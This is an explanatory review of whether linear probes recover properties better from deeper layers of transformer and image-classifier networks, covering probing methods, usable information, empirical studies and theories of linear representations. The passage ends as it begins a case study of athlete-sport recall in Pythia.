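# Does linear encoding of properties increase with depth in transformer language models?

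## What a linear probe measures and what is claimed about depth

A neural network computes its output in stages called layers. Each layer takes in a list of numbers and produces another, and none of the numbers is labeled. To find out what a network has computed by a given layer, researchers often train a much smaller model, called a probe, to predict some property of the input from that layer's numbers alone. The property might be a word's part of speech, whether a sentence is true, or the position of the pieces in a board game. If the probe is a linear classifier and it succeeds, a weighted sum of the numbers is enough to recover the property.

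Researchers often say that networks hold such properties in a nonlinear form in their early layers and in an increasingly linear form later on. They usually credit the idea to Alain and Bengio's *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes* (2016), which applied linear probes to image classifiers, and to Belinkov's *Probing Classifiers* (2021), a survey of the method in language processing. The idea combines two claims, that linear probe scores rise with depth and that the early layers already hold the properties in a nonlinear form while those scores are still low. Rising scores do not settle whether the second claim is true.

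### Layers, token positions and probes

A transformer, the architecture behind most current language models, first cuts text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. It turns each token into a vector of several hundred to tens of thousands of numbers, and it keeps one such vector for every token position all the way through the network. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, call this running vector the residual stream. Layers only add to it. If $h_j^{(l)}$ stands for the vector at position $j$ after layer $l$, then

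$$h_j^{(l)} = h_j^{(0)} + \sum_{k=1}^{l}\left(\mathrm{attention}_j^{(k)} + \mathrm{MLP}_j^{(k)}\right).$$

Only the attention term moves information between positions, with each attention head taking information from the vector at one position and adding it to the vector at another. The MLP (multilayer perceptron, a small network with a hidden layer) works on each position separately. A linear map called the unembedding then turns the last layer's vector into scores for the next token. A *representation* is one of these vectors, at one layer and one position.

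Elhage and colleagues stress that every component begins by applying a linear map to the residual stream, which is one reason researchers are interested in linear probes. If a weighted sum of the vector's entries recovers a property, the next attention head or MLP could extract that property in its first step. The network would need some further computation before it could use a property that only a nonlinear probe can recover.

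The standard linear probe takes a representation $h$ and computes

$$g(h) = \mathrm{softmax}(Wh + b),$$

where $W$ has one row of weights per class and the softmax turns the resulting scores into probabilities. The researcher freezes the network and adjusts only $W$ and $b$, so the probe cannot influence what it measures. Alain and Bengio point out that this training problem is convex, which means it has no local minima to get stuck in. Some researchers use ridge regression instead. Li and Subramani (2025), in *Model Internal Sleuthing*, stack the training representations as the rows of a matrix $X$ and the labels as the rows of $Y$, and obtain the weights in one step as $(X^\top X + \lambda I)^{-1}X^\top Y$, where $\lambda$ penalises large weights.

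Their nonlinear probe puts a hidden layer of 64 units in between:

$$g(h) = \mathrm{softmax}\big(W_2\,\mathrm{ReLU}(W_1 h)\big), \qquad \mathrm{ReLU}(x) = \max(0, x).$$

A nonlinear probe can learn a curved decision boundary. The *probe gap* is the nonlinear probe's score minus the linear probe's score on the same representations. A wide gap suggests that the representations encode the property in a form no weighted sum can recover, though a more flexible probe is also better at memorising its training examples.

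How well a linear probe must do before a property counts as linearly accessible is a matter of choice, and Lee, Canby and colleagues (2026), in *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, offer a definition that forces the choice into the open. Fix a model $M$, a location $l$ in it, a distribution of inputs $\mathcal{D}$, and a property $y$ together with an error measure $\ell$ and a tolerance $\varepsilon$. The model represents the property linearly at $l$ if some $W$ and $b$ exist for which

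$$\mathbb{E}_{x\sim\mathcal{D}}\left[\ell\big(W h^{(l)}(x) + b,\; y(x)\big)\right] \le \varepsilon.$$

If the error measure is 1 for a wrong class and 0 for a right one, the left side is one minus the probe's accuracy, and the condition is that some linear probe reaches a stated accuracy. Changing any of these items can change whether the condition holds. Lee and colleagues note that GloVe, a set of word vectors from 2014, solved 75% of one collection of analogies by vector arithmetic and under 30% of a larger one. They argue that the linear representation hypothesis, the idea that networks represent features as directions in activation space, cannot be tested until someone specifies these items. A claim about depth then concerns what happens when $l$ varies and the other items stay fixed.

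A property is *nonlinearly encoded* at a location when a nonlinear probe meets the tolerance there and no linear probe does. That a property is encoded, linearly or nonlinearly, does not imply that the network uses it to produce its output. Lee and colleagues treat whether the network uses it as a separate question, which requires intervening on the representation to test.

### A property that no line can separate

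Suppose a representation consists of two numbers, $a$ and $b$, each either +1 or −1, with the four combinations equally common. The property is "$a$ differs from $b$" (exclusive or).

| $a$ | $b$ | $a$ differs from $b$ | ReLU($a+b$) | ReLU($-a-b$) | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| +1 | +1 | no | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| −1 | −1 | no | 0 | 2 | 2 |
| +1 | −1 | yes | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| −1 | +1 | yes | 0 | 0 | 0 |

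A linear probe computes a score $w_1a + w_2b + c$ and classifies a point as "yes" when the score is positive. The scores of the two "yes" points add up to $2c$, and so do the scores of the two "no" points. Classifying all four points correctly would require the first total to be positive and the second to be zero or negative, which is impossible because they are equal. A linear probe can therefore classify at most three of the points correctly. For example, the rule "yes when $a - b > 1$" misses only $(-1, +1)$.

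A logistic probe trained in the usual way does worse than that line. With all its weights at zero, it gives every point a probability of one half. The errors on the four points then push each weight equally in both directions (for the weight on $a$, the pushes are ½, −½, −½ and ½), so the gradient is zero. Because the loss is convex, this is the minimum, and the trained probe does no better than chance even though $a$ and $b$ together determine the answer.

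Suppose an MLP layer computes the two ReLU terms in the table and adds their sum to the residual stream along a new direction. The sum is 2 when $a$ and $b$ agree and 0 when they differ. One layer later, a linear probe can classify every case correctly with the rule "yes when the sum is below 1". A nonlinear probe on the earlier layer could have learned the same two hidden units, so the probe gap is large at the first layer and zero at the next. This is the pattern people mean when they say that networks untangle properties with depth.

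Two points from this example also apply to real networks. First, whether a property is linearly accessible depends on the data. If $(-1,+1)$ is removed from the dataset, the rule $a - b > 1$ becomes perfect, so the same property in the same representation is now linearly accessible. Second, a property can be encoded nonlinearly just because its components are encoded. Once $a$ and $b$ are linearly accessible, "both are +1" and "at least one is +1" are too, since a line can cut off one corner. "$a$ differs from $b$" is then encoded nonlinearly, whether or not the network ever uses it. A wide gap in an early layer may therefore mean only that the components are present and no layer has yet combined them.

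### Information and usable information

A deeper layer in this example seems to have gained something, and information theory appears to forbid that. The mutual information $I(Y;H)$ between a property $Y$ and a representation $H$ is the number of bits by which knowledge of $H$ reduces uncertainty about $Y$, for an observer with unlimited powers of calculation. If a network computes $H_2$ from $H_1$ alone, the *data processing inequality* holds:

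$$I(Y;H_2) \le I(Y;H_1).$$

Processing an input can preserve or lose information about it, but cannot add any. Alain and Bengio started from the puzzle that linear probes nevertheless predicted an image's class better from deeper layers. Whether a photograph contains a lion is at most one bit, and the pixels already contain that bit. To show that the form of information matters, they printed a picture of a lion beside a hex dump of an image file. The dump contains at least as much information as the picture, but it doesn't help a person who has to decide quickly whether to run. In the example with $a$ and $b$, mutual information is one bit at both layers, and only the form of that bit changes.

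Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure*, concluded from the inequality that a perfect probe would teach us about language but not about BERT (an early transformer language model), provided no two sentences produce the same vectors. One could then in principle recover a sentence from its vectors, so together they contain exactly as much information about syntax as the sentence does. Hewitt, Ethayarajh and colleagues (2021), in *Conditional probing*, took the same result as a reason to stop using mutual information as the measure, because a function that assigns every sentence its own integer would score as high as BERT despite being less useful.

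Their replacement comes from Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2020), in *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints*. *Usable information* is information available to a limited reader. Choose a family $\mathcal{V}$ of prediction rules that the reader may use, and let $H_{\mathcal{V}}(Y\mid H)$ be the lowest average value of $-\log p(Y)$ that any rule in the family can achieve when given $H$. Then

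$$I_{\mathcal{V}}(H \to Y) = H_{\mathcal{V}}(Y \mid \varnothing) - H_{\mathcal{V}}(Y \mid H),$$

where $\varnothing$ stands for no input. If $\mathcal{V}$ contains every function, this is ordinary mutual information again. If it contains only linear maps followed by a softmax, as in the experiments of Hewitt and colleagues, then a linear probe's cross-entropy on held-out data is an estimate of the last term, $H_{\mathcal{V}}(Y \mid H)$, and the lower it is, the more usable information there is. For "$a$ differs from $b$", a linear reader has zero bits at the first layer and one bit at the second.

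Computation can create usable information. Xu and colleagues give the example of decryption, which adds no information in Shannon's sense but lets a reader learn what a message is about. *Data Checklist* (2024) explains that a computed feature contains no new information but can make existing information more usable. *Bridging Functional and Representational Similarity via Usable Information* (2026) describes a representation with high total information about a property but low usable information, because the encoding is highly nonlinear. A linear score can therefore rise with depth without violating the data processing inequality.

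In a transformer, even ordinary mutual information can rise with depth at a single position. The inequality compares whole layers, but a probe usually sees only one position. Through attention, the vector at position $j$ in one layer also depends on vectors at other positions in the layer before.

Pimentel and colleagues give the example of the word *love*, which is the subject of "love is blind" and the object of "greed can blind love". Before the first attention layer, the vector for *love* contains only the word and perhaps its position in the sentence, so no probe can extract a grammatical role that depends on the other words. In BERT, later layers can supply the missing context because attention runs in both directions. In a GPT-type model, attention passes information only from earlier positions to later ones, so the vector for *love* at the start of the first sentence receives nothing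 from "is blind" at any depth.

### Why an early layer may score low

A linear probe may do badly in an early layer because information about the property has not reached the probed position, because the information is there in nonlinear form, or because the probe had too little training data to detect it.

A nonlinear probe at the same position is the obvious way to tell whether a property that a linear probe misses is absent there or encoded nonlinearly. If the nonlinear probe succeeds without memorising, the property is encoded nonlinearly. If it fails but a probe with access to every position succeeds, the information is probably still elsewhere in the sentence.

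Strictly speaking, information reaches the last position almost at once. In *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible*, Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues (2025) proved that different prompts almost surely produce different last-position vectors in decoder-only (GPT-type) transformers, both at initialisation and after any finite number of training steps. They also compared these vectors across 100,000 prompts, about five billion pairs, and found no two identical in any model or layer tested. They conclude that probes do not fail because information is missing.

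That conclusion assumes a probe of unlimited power. The differences in early layers are tiny. In Llama-3.1-8B, the closest pair of vectors was 0.001 apart after the first layer, 0.129 halfway through and 0.620 at the end, though some of that growth may occur only because residual-stream vectors tend to get longer with depth. A probe of ordinary size, trained on a few thousand examples, will not recover a grammatical relation from differences as small as those in the early layers. Saying that information "has not reached this position" therefore has to mean that a reasonable probe could not extract it there, and whether the information counts as absent or nonlinearly encoded depends on which probes one considers reasonable.

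A probe can fail because it has too little training data. Xu and colleagues prove a bound on the error in estimating usable information from a sample. For linear probes, the bound shrinks with the square root of the number of examples, so halving it takes four times the data. More flexible probes generally start from a larger error. A nonlinear probe's failure on a small dataset is therefore weak evidence that the information is absent.

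In theory, BERT's vector for a word in context contains at least as much information about the word's part of speech as the word alone does. But Pimentel and colleagues' estimates for BERT came out slightly below the word-only baseline in six of eleven languages, which they attributed to the finite training set. The shortfall was largest in Turkish, at 4.2% of the total uncertainty, even though they had 37,769 training tokens and picked the best of 50 probes for each estimate.

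### The two claims

The *depth claim* is that properties become more linearly accessible in later layers. The *early-nonlinearity claim* is that early layers typically encode properties nonlinearly.

Linear-probe scores that rise from layer to layer, with the property, data and probe type held fixed, support the claim that linear encoding increases with depth, while scores that stay flat, fall or peak early count against it. *Emergence of Linear Truth Encodings in Language Models* (2025) found supporting evidence in Pythia-6.9B, an open model with 32 layers, where a linearly decodable signal for truth builds up gradually across many layers. *Time in the Residual Stream* (2026) found evidence against the claim when it measured how well linear boundaries could separate texts by temporal horizon, roughly the length of time at issue. Its two measures, the Fisher ratio and Cohen's d, both compare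 the distance between classes with the spread within them. In every model tested, both measures peaked between 19% and 33% of the way through the network and then declined.

How strongly an early peak counts against the claim depends on how strictly the claim is read. The strict version is that linear encoding improves at every layer, which is close to what Alain and Bengio reported for image classifiers. A single early peak refutes it for that model and that property. An early peak is consistent with the looser version, that some later layer beats the first. The looser version would also fit the observation of Lee and colleagues that studies tend to find the clearest linear structure in intermediate layers.

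Curves that fall with depth also need careful interpretation. Hewitt and colleagues found that usable information about part of speech declines in the later layers of RoBERTa, a relative of BERT. They then gave the probe the original word embedding alongside each layer's vector and subtracted what the probe could do with the embedding alone. The information that came from context persisted into deeper layers, and only the information already in the embedding faded.

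Testing the early-nonlinearity claim requires both a linear and a nonlinear probe. Suppose a linear probe scores 60% in layer 2 and 95% in layer 20. If a nonlinear probe scores 94% in layer 2, that layer already encoded the property, and the early-nonlinearity claim is correct in this case. If the nonlinear probe scores 62%, the information most likely arrived later, so the early-nonlinearity claim fails but the depth claim still holds. Alain and Bengio trained only linear probes, whose scores would be the same in both cases, so their results cannot distinguish between them.

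A gap between nonlinear and linear probe accuracy that grows with depth would also count against the claim. Li and Subramani, who probed 25 models, report something like this for lexical identity (which dictionary word a form such as *walked* belongs to), but their evidence is weak. They describe lexical identity as prominent in early layers and "increasingly non-linear" in deeper ones. However, the nonlinear probe was only slightly more accurate than the linear one, and once they subtracted what each probe could achieve by memorising, the linear probe did better on average at every depth. Inflection, such as tense or number, stayed linearly accessible throughout, with accuracy near 0.9 or above in English.

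The early-nonlinearity claim also needs a limit on the probe. Given the theorem of Nikolaou and colleagues, a probe with no limit on its size or data could recover anything the prompt determines from the last position of an early layer. Every property that is not yet linear would then count as nonlinearly encoded, making the claim trivially true. The claim is informative only for a stated and fairly modest nonlinear probe. One property with a wide early gap is enough to prove that the pattern occurs, but showing that it "typically" occurs takes a broad and fairly chosen range of properties.

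## The first experiments, on image classifiers

Alain and Bengio probed four image classifiers for the class that each network was learning to predict. Three of the networks were convolutional, meaning that most of their layers slide small filters across the picture to produce a stack of filtered pictures called channels. The fourth was a 128-layer network that they expected to fail.

### A probe on every layer

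Alain and Bengio gave each layer its own probe and blocked the probes' gradients from reaching the network. This let them train the probes while the network was still learning and track each probe's error over time.

The main practical difficulty was the size of the probes' inputs. The first layers of Inception v3, one of the convolutional networks, turn a photograph into a few million numbers. A linear probe with a separate weight for each number in each class's score takes up gigabytes, more than the network itself, and could memorise its training images. Alain and Bengio therefore reduced the inputs. In ResNet-50 they pooled each channel into a single number, and in Inception v3 they picked 1,000 numbers at random from each layer.

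The smallest network has two convolutional layers and two fully connected layers, and classifies MNIST handwritten digits. After training, the linear probes' error fell at every step through the network, with one small exception. But error also fell with depth before training, when the weights were random, from 8% to 2%, with the largest drop at the first ReLU. A fall in probe error with depth therefore doesn't prove that the network learned to produce it.

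ResNet-50 sorts photographs into the 1,000 classes of ImageNet, so a probe that guesses at random is wrong 99.9% of the time. The network has 16 blocks, and each adds its output to a running representation, much as a transformer layer does.

| Part of ResNet-50 | Channels | Probe error after each block |
|---|---|---|
| Input | 3 | 0.99 |
| Blocks 1–3 | 256 | 0.94, 0.89, 0.88 |
| Blocks 4–7 | 512 | 0.87, 0.82, 0.79, 0.76 |
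| Blocks 8–13 | 1,024 | 0.77, 0.69, 0.67, 0.62, 0.57, 0.51 |
| Blocks 14–16 | 2,048 | 0.41, 0.39, 0.31 |

The error rose only once, by one point, at block 8. The blocks are not quite comparable, however, because after pooling a probe received 256 numbers in the first blocks and 2,048 in the last. At the input it received three, one per colour, which makes an error of 0.99 almost inevitable. In *Do Vision Transformers See Like Convolutional Neural Networks?*, Raghu, Unterthiner and colleagues (2021) addressed this problem in their own ResNets by cutting the early channels into patches, so that every layer supplied roughly as many numbers as the final one. This worked only slightly better than simple pooling, so the growing number of channels probably explains little of the fall in error.

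Inception v3 gave an almost perfectly smooth curve across 17 probes after two weeks of training. Here too the sampling was uneven, since a sample of 1,000 numbers is a quarter of a layer with 4,000 but about 0.2% of one with 426,320. Alain and Bengio acknowledge that they found no fair solution, but 13 of the 17 layers had more than 100,000 numbers.

The 128-layer network shows that adding layers does not by itself increase linear encoding. It was too deep to train on MNIST in the normal way, so Alain and Bengio added a connection that bypassed the first half. The network then trained successfully, but the probes found no useful signal in the bypassed half, even though its weights were not zero.

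### The explanation and what it leaves open

Alain and Bengio attribute the pattern to the last layer, which is a linear map, so the training loss pushes the final representation towards being linearly separable by class. They regard any separability in earlier layers as a by-product. Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding Deep Neural Networks via Linear Separability of Hidden Layers*, prove a narrow version of this for a network with one hidden layer. If the output weights are always the best possible, an update improves training accuracy exactly when it makes the hidden layer more separable. The theorem covers only the layer next to the output, so it does not explain why block 5 of ResNet-50 should do better than block 4. Alain and Bengio did not claim to explain this either. They found the regularity surprising because the training objective does not require it, and wrote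 that it called for deeper investigation.

They also considered probes with more than one layer, which several people had suggested, but decided this was premature because adding layers removes the guarantee of a single best solution.

The study therefore doesn't test the early-nonlinearity claim, though the claim must hold here in a weak sense. Everything that reaches ResNet-50's last block has passed through its first, so the other 15 blocks act as a nonlinear probe on the first block's output, and that probe is accurate. But a fair test needs a modest probe, and this one has dozens of layers and was trained on over a million images. The study didn't measure how much a small MLP on the first block's output would have improved on the linear probe's 6% accuracy.

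The untrained MNIST network comes closer to a fair test. Its random layers could not add information about the digits, so the information behind the extra six points of accuracy must already have been in the pixels, in a form that a linear probe misses. However, that result is about raw pixels, and a linear probe on them already classified 92% of the digits correctly.

Even the weak argument does not carry over to a transformer probed at one token position, because attention can bring in information from elsewhere.

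### An earlier study with nonlinear classifiers

Montavon, Braun and Müller (2011), in *Kernel Analysis of Deep Networks*, had already measured how class information changes from layer to layer, using a nonlinear classifier whose complexity they could control. They took a layer's representations $f_l(x)$ of 10,000 images and computed the similarity of every pair:

$$k_l(x,x') = \exp\left(-\frac{\lVert f_l(x)-f_l(x')\rVert^2}{2\sigma^2}\right).$$

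The leading eigenvectors of the resulting matrix give each image new coordinates that depend nonlinearly on its representation. Montavon and colleagues fitted a linear classifier to the first $d$ coordinates and recorded its error, $e(d)$. When $d$ is small, the classifier can draw only simple boundaries between classes, and each additional coordinate allows more complex ones.

On handwritten digits and small greyscale photographs, predicting the class from later layers gave lower errors with fewer coordinates. Montavon and colleagues conclude that information about the class is spread over many coordinates at first and gradually becomes concentrated in the leading ones. This is better evidence than Alain and Bengio's that early layers hold the class in a tangled form. We still can't calculate a probe gap from it, because Montavon and colleagues did not fit an ordinary linear probe to the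 same layers.

The size of the effect is also doubtful. Montavon and colleagues trained each network until it misclassified only 2.5% of its 10,000 training images, then analysed those same images. Similar networks trained on the full set of photographs misclassified between 32% and 48% of new ones. Some of the neat separation in the last layers is therefore probably memorisation.

How class separation changed with depth depended on the network and the task. On digits, most of the separation happened in the first layers of a plain fully connected network, but in the last layers of a convolutional one. On photographs, the plain network hardly separated the classes until its last layer, while the separation in the convolutional network was spread across its layers. A higher learning rate also shifted separation towards the first layers.

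### Labels outside the training task

If separability is a by-product of the training objective, it should be weaker for labels that the objective does not involve. Montavon and colleagues tested this by training networks to detect whether a picture had been flipped vertically, and measuring how well each layer separated the digits or objects. The layers of the plain network did not improve this separation, but the first layers of the convolutional network did, which suggests that architecture can produce some of the rise in separability even when the network is not trained on the labels being measured.

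In *The Tunnel Effect*, Masarczyk, Ostaszewski and colleagues (2023) found that in the later layers of one network, the depth claim barely held for the network's training classes and failed for other classes. They trained a 19-layer convolutional network on CIFAR-10, a dataset of small images in ten classes. By layer 7, a linear probe for those classes had reached 98% of the network's final accuracy. The remaining layers, which they call the tunnel, mostly compressed the representations, until the number of directions with appreciable variation was close to the number of classes. Probes for ten other classes, from the related dataset CIFAR-100, did best around the start of the tunnel and got worse after that.

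Harun, Lee and colleagues (2024) trained 64 networks and 8,604 linear probes to measure how common this late decline is, in *What Variables Affect Out-of-Distribution Generalization in Pretrained Models?* They compared accuracy on unfamiliar datasets at the second-to-last layer with accuracy at the best layer. In 39 networks, the second-to-last layer kept less than 80% of the best accuracy, and the loss was negligible in only four. But most of these networks had trained on fairly small datasets, often at low resolution. More classes, larger pictures, and random cropping and flipping of the training images all reduced the decline. Among eight widely used networks trained on full ImageNet, the decline was absent in most and weak in the two versions of ResNet-50. Whether a network was convolutional or a transformer mattered least of all the variables they examined.

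Odonnat, Gnassounou and colleagues (2026) tested the by-product explanation most directly, in *Probing Transformer Representations Layer by Layer, Module by Module*. They probed every layer of a pretrained vision model for the classes of a new dataset, then fine-tuned the model on that dataset and probed it again. When the new images differed a lot from the pretraining data, accuracy peaked in the intermediate layers before fine-tuning, but rose steadily towards the last layer afterwards. The architecture and the labels were the same both times, so training on those labels produced the steady rise that Alain and Bengio had seen.

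Their larger survey, with nearly 90,000 probes on 15 vision transformers and 18 datasets, gives a sense of the decline's size. For the 307-million-parameter model in each of four families, the average gain from searching every layer and its components, rather than using the last layer's output, was between 1.7 and 4.4 points. The best place to probe was still most often in the last layer, but inside its MLP rather than in the residual stream. The gains were larger for unfamiliar images, such as the hand-drawn sketches in the Quickdraw dataset.

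Changing the test images can move the peak even when the classes stay the same. When Odonnat and colleagues trained probes on clean CIFAR-10 images and tested them on corrupted ones, the best layer moved earlier as the corruption got worse. Uselis and Oh (2025), in *Intermediate Layer Classifiers for OOD generalization*, likewise found that intermediate layers often generalise better than the second-to-last layer when the data distribution shifts.

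### Vision transformers

A vision transformer cuts a picture into patches and treats each patch as a token. Many of these models add a class token, whose final vector goes to the classifier. In *An unsupervised tour through the hidden pathways of deep neural networks*, Doimo (2025) repeated Alain and Bengio's experiment on the class token of such a model and on the 152-layer ResNet-152, using 300 ImageNet classes. Accuracy rose almost linearly with depth in both, peaking only at the end of ResNet-152 and levelling off around block 18 of the transformer. Accuracy on a coarser label, animal or object, levelled off earlier, around layer 124 of ResNet-152 and block 11 of the transformer. Each class belongs to one of these two groups, so a network can separate the groups without first separating all 300 classes.

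The curve looks different at other token positions. Raghu and colleagues trained probes on individual patch tokens, with ten labelled pictures per class. In the higher layers, these probes did poorly on a model with a class token but well on a model that averages all its tokens before classifying. They suggest the likely reason is that patch tokens stay tied to their own part of the picture when the model does not classify from them. This fits the by-product explanation, since separability grew where the training loss applied.

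Training can also reduce linear separability in early layers. *The Confusion is Real* (2026) tracked linear probes during the training of a vision transformer called EffViT, and reports that separability in the early layers first rose and then declined in versions with 4, 8 and 12 layers. When separability rises with depth in a trained model, part of that rise may therefore come from early layers that lost separability during training.

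Image networks trained for other objectives have their best features before the last layer. In *Perception Encoder*, Bolya, Huang and colleagues (2025) trained a large vision transformer to match pictures with captions. The best features for reading text, estimating depth and tracking objects were in intermediate layers, at a different layer for each task, and further training could bring them to the output. *Uncovering the Latent Potential of Deep Intermediate Representations* (2026) lists similar results for networks that learned to colour in greyscale pictures and for models such as iGPT, which generate a picture piece by piece. Their middle layers are the best for classification.

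iGPT is the closest of these to a language model, because its last layer has to predict what comes next. Doimo examined it with a measure that needs no probe, the share of a picture's 30 nearest neighbours that belong to the same class. The share reached 35% around layer 20 and dropped to zero by the end.

A vision transformer may not rely on class information even when a linear probe can easily decode it. *Analyzing Vision Transformers for Image Classification in Class Embedding Space* (2023) trained a linear probe for every token position and layer, ranked the tokens by how clearly the probes could identify the class from them, and removed the tokens in that order. The ranking did not significantly predict which tokens mattered to the model's decision.

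## Theoretical arguments for and against growing linearity

Researchers train an image classifier on the same labels they later probe for, but they train a language model only to predict the next token. Anyone who expects its representations to become more linear with depth therefore has to explain why this training would have that effect on properties such as tense, truth or the sport an athlete plays. Most of the arguments cover only certain properties and certain layers, which differ from one argument to the next.

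### What the output layer requires

A language model's last step is a linear map followed by a softmax. Let $h_L$ be the last layer's vector at the current position and $u_y$ the part of the unembedding that belongs to token $y$. The probability of $y$ is proportional to $\exp(h_L^\top u_y)$. For two candidate tokens the normalising sum cancels:

$$\log\frac{P(\text{queen}\mid x)}{P(\text{king}\mid x)} = h_L^\top\,(u_{\text{queen}} - u_{\text{king}}).$$

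A weighted sum of the entries of $h_L$ therefore gives the difference between the model's logits for any two tokens. If the model reliably gives "queen" a higher logit than "king" when the text is about a woman, a linear probe can recover that difference from the last layer. This conclusion holds only for properties that determine which next token is more likely, and only at the last layer.

Gender in general needs more than this, because one direction has to work for king and queen, man and woman, and every other such pair. Park, Choe and Veitch (2023), in *The Linear Representation Hypothesis and the Geometry of Large Language Models*, make that an assumption. In their terms, a concept has an unembedding representation $\bar\gamma$ if $u_{Y(1)} - u_{Y(0)}$ points in the direction $\bar\gamma$ for every pair of tokens $Y(0), Y(1)$ that differ only in the concept. They then prove that

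$$\mathrm{logit}\,P\big(Y(1) \mid Y(0)\text{ or }Y(1),\, x\big) = \alpha\, h_L^\top \bar\gamma, \qquad \alpha > 0.$$

The factor $\alpha$ may change from pair to pair, but the direction stays the same. The proof takes one line given the assumption, so the argument depends on whether the assumption holds. They checked it for 27 concepts in LLaMA-2 7B, an open model from Meta. For 26 of them, the differences within pairs aligned with the concept's average direction much more closely than differences between random words did. The exception was the relation between a thing and its parts.

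They also tested the directions on whole passages. The direction from French words to their Spanish translations separated French Wikipedia text from Spanish, while the gender direction did not. This is expected, since the language of a passage determines the language of its next word. *The Geometry of Categorical and Hierarchical Concepts in Large Language Models* (Park, Choe and colleagues, 2025) extends the definitions to concepts that have no natural opposite, such as being about an animal.

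In *On the Origins of Linear Representations in Large Language Models*, Jiang, Rajendran and colleagues (2024) use a simplified model of language to explain why training would give all these pairs a common direction. There are $m$ yes-or-no concepts, and each token stands for one complete combination $c$ of them. A context $d$ determines some concepts and leaves the others open. For example, "The ruler of a kingdom is a" determines royalty but not gender. The language model learns a vector $f(d)$ for each context and $g(c)$ for each token, and its probabilities are the softmax of $f(d)^\top g(c)$.

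Take one concept, and let $\Delta_c$ be the difference between the vectors of two tokens that agree on everything else. Suppose the model has learned that the odds of this concept are the same in every context that leaves it open, whatever the other concepts are. This is true if the concepts are independent. Then $f(d)^\top \Delta_c$ is the same number for every $c$, so for any two combinations $c$ and $c'$

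$$f(d)^\top(\Delta_c - \Delta_{c'}) = 0.$$

Within the space that these contexts span, the step from "king" to "queen" is the same as the step from "man" to "woman".

The second result of Jiang and colleagues does not assume that concepts are independent, which real concepts rarely are. When a context determines a concept's value, every token with the wrong value must get a probability close to zero, so $f(d)^\top\Delta_c$ must become very large in magnitude. They prove that gradient descent on a simplified version of this problem, with contexts that determine a single concept, turns all the $\Delta_c$ towards the same direction. If the context vectors are learned too, and all the vectors start out orthogonal and equal in length, the difference between the two context vectors also turns towards that direction.

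In simulations with three to seven concepts, the average cosine similarity between these differences (1 means exactly parallel) was at least 0.97. In LLaMA-2, contexts and tokens aligned much more weakly, though matching concepts aligned better than unrelated ones.

### Why the theorems stop at the last layer

It is tempting to cite these theorems for linear structure anywhere in a network. To see why that fails, write the last vector as $h_L = F_l(h_l)$, where $F_l$ stands for all the layers after layer $l$, with the other positions held fixed. The log-odds of two tokens become

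$$F_l(h_l)^\top(u_{\text{queen}} - u_{\text{king}}).$$

This is linear in $h_l$ if $F_l$ is linear, but $F_l$ contains attention and MLPs, which are nonlinear. The loss depends on $h_l$ only through $F_l(h_l)$, so two networks that end with the same $h_L$ have the same loss, even if one encodes gender at layer $l$ in a form that no weighted sum can recover. The proof only requires that some later layer convert gender to a linear form, as the ReLU layer did in the example with $a$ and $b$.

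The simplified model of Jiang and colleagues has no earlier layers, because its function $f$ is a table that maps each context directly to a vector. They consider it a strength that their result does not depend on the architecture, but this also means it has no bearing on depth. Park and colleagues state that they do not address the activations of intermediate layers. Lee and colleagues raise the same limitation in their survey, and add that later researchers have nonetheless used the theorems to justify linear methods at other layers.

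### Small corrections to a running vector

Extending the argument from the last layer to earlier ones requires an assumption about how much each layer contributes, and residual connections suggest one. Since $h_L$ is $h_l$ plus everything that later layers add, the preference for "queen" over "king" is a sum of contributions (ignoring the normalisation before the unembedding). Training constrains only the total, but if the layers contribute evenly, the total builds up gradually with depth.

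Jastrzębski, Arpit and colleagues (2017), in *Residual Connections Encourage Iterative Inference*, gave a reason to expect this in image networks. A residual block computes $h_{i+1} = h_i + F_i(h_i)$, where $F_i$ is now the output of a single block. Let $\mathcal{L}(h_i)$ be the loss that would result from sending $h_i$ straight to the final classifier. If every block's correction is small, then to first order

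$$\mathcal{L}(h_L) \approx \mathcal{L}(h_i) + \sum_{j=i}^{L-1} F_j(h_j)\cdot\frac{\partial \mathcal{L}(h_j)}{\partial h_j}.$$

Training lowers the left side, and it can do so by making each term of the sum negative. A term is negative when the block's correction points against the gradient. Each block then acts like one step of gradient descent, applied to the representation instead of the weights, and the final classifier would do slightly better after every block. If that classifier is linear, whatever it predicts becomes more linearly accessible in small, regular steps. This would explain the "greedy" aspect that Alain and Bengio noticed in the representations of ResNet-50.

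Jastrzębski and colleagues tested the prediction on four residual networks trained on CIFAR-10. The corrections did point against the gradient in all blocks, most strongly in the later ones. They also attached a classifier after each block in the last stage of a network, and accuracy rose very gradually from one block to the next. The later blocks mainly changed the classification of images that were already close to the decision boundary.

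In two of the four networks, however, the first few blocks changed the representation drastically, adding corrections up to twice its length, and removing the first block ruined the network's accuracy. The premise that corrections are small fails in those early blocks. The argument therefore applies only to later layers, and only to properties that the output depends on.

This result also does not apply directly to linear probes. The classifiers in these experiments applied a normalisation, a ReLU and an average before their linear map, so their scores are not linear-probe scores. More importantly, the argument concerns only the final readout, whereas researchers train a new probe for each layer. A new probe might find the class in an early layer along a direction that the final classifier does not use. Probe accuracy could then stay flat across layers in which the network's own readout improves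 steadily.

### Many later readers

Every attention head and MLP in a transformer starts with a linear map, as the unembedding does, and this leads to an argument about the middle of the network.

Once its attention weights are set, an attention head copies a fixed linear function of the vectors it attends to. It can therefore copy one property and leave the rest behind only if that property is already encoded linearly. An MLP could decode a nonlinear encoding with its own hidden units. But if twenty later components use the same property, each would need hidden units for the same decoding, whereas one earlier MLP could do it for all of them. Properties that many components use should therefore become linear by the time the first component uses them, which may be well before the last layer.

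The argument's weak point is the assumption that training finds the more efficient solution. Lee and colleagues trace the idea to a 2023 note by Henighan and Olah and call it largely speculative. A network can also get around the restriction on heads, since a head can copy the information needed to compute a property and an MLP at the new position can combine it. If only one MLP uses a property, decoding it earlier saves nothing. Even if the argument is right, it gives no reason for linearity to keep increasing once the property is easy to read.

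### The sport of an athlete with a two-token name

The case for early nonlinearity starts from properties that depend on a combination of tokens. One example is the sport an athlete plays. *Fact Finding* (Nanda, Rajamanoharan et al., 2023), a series of posts from Google DeepMind's interpretability team, examines in detail how Pythia 2.8B, a 32-layer language model, recalls this fact. The 1,500 athletes in the study all played baseball, basketball or American football, and the model gave each athlete's correct sport a probability above 50%.

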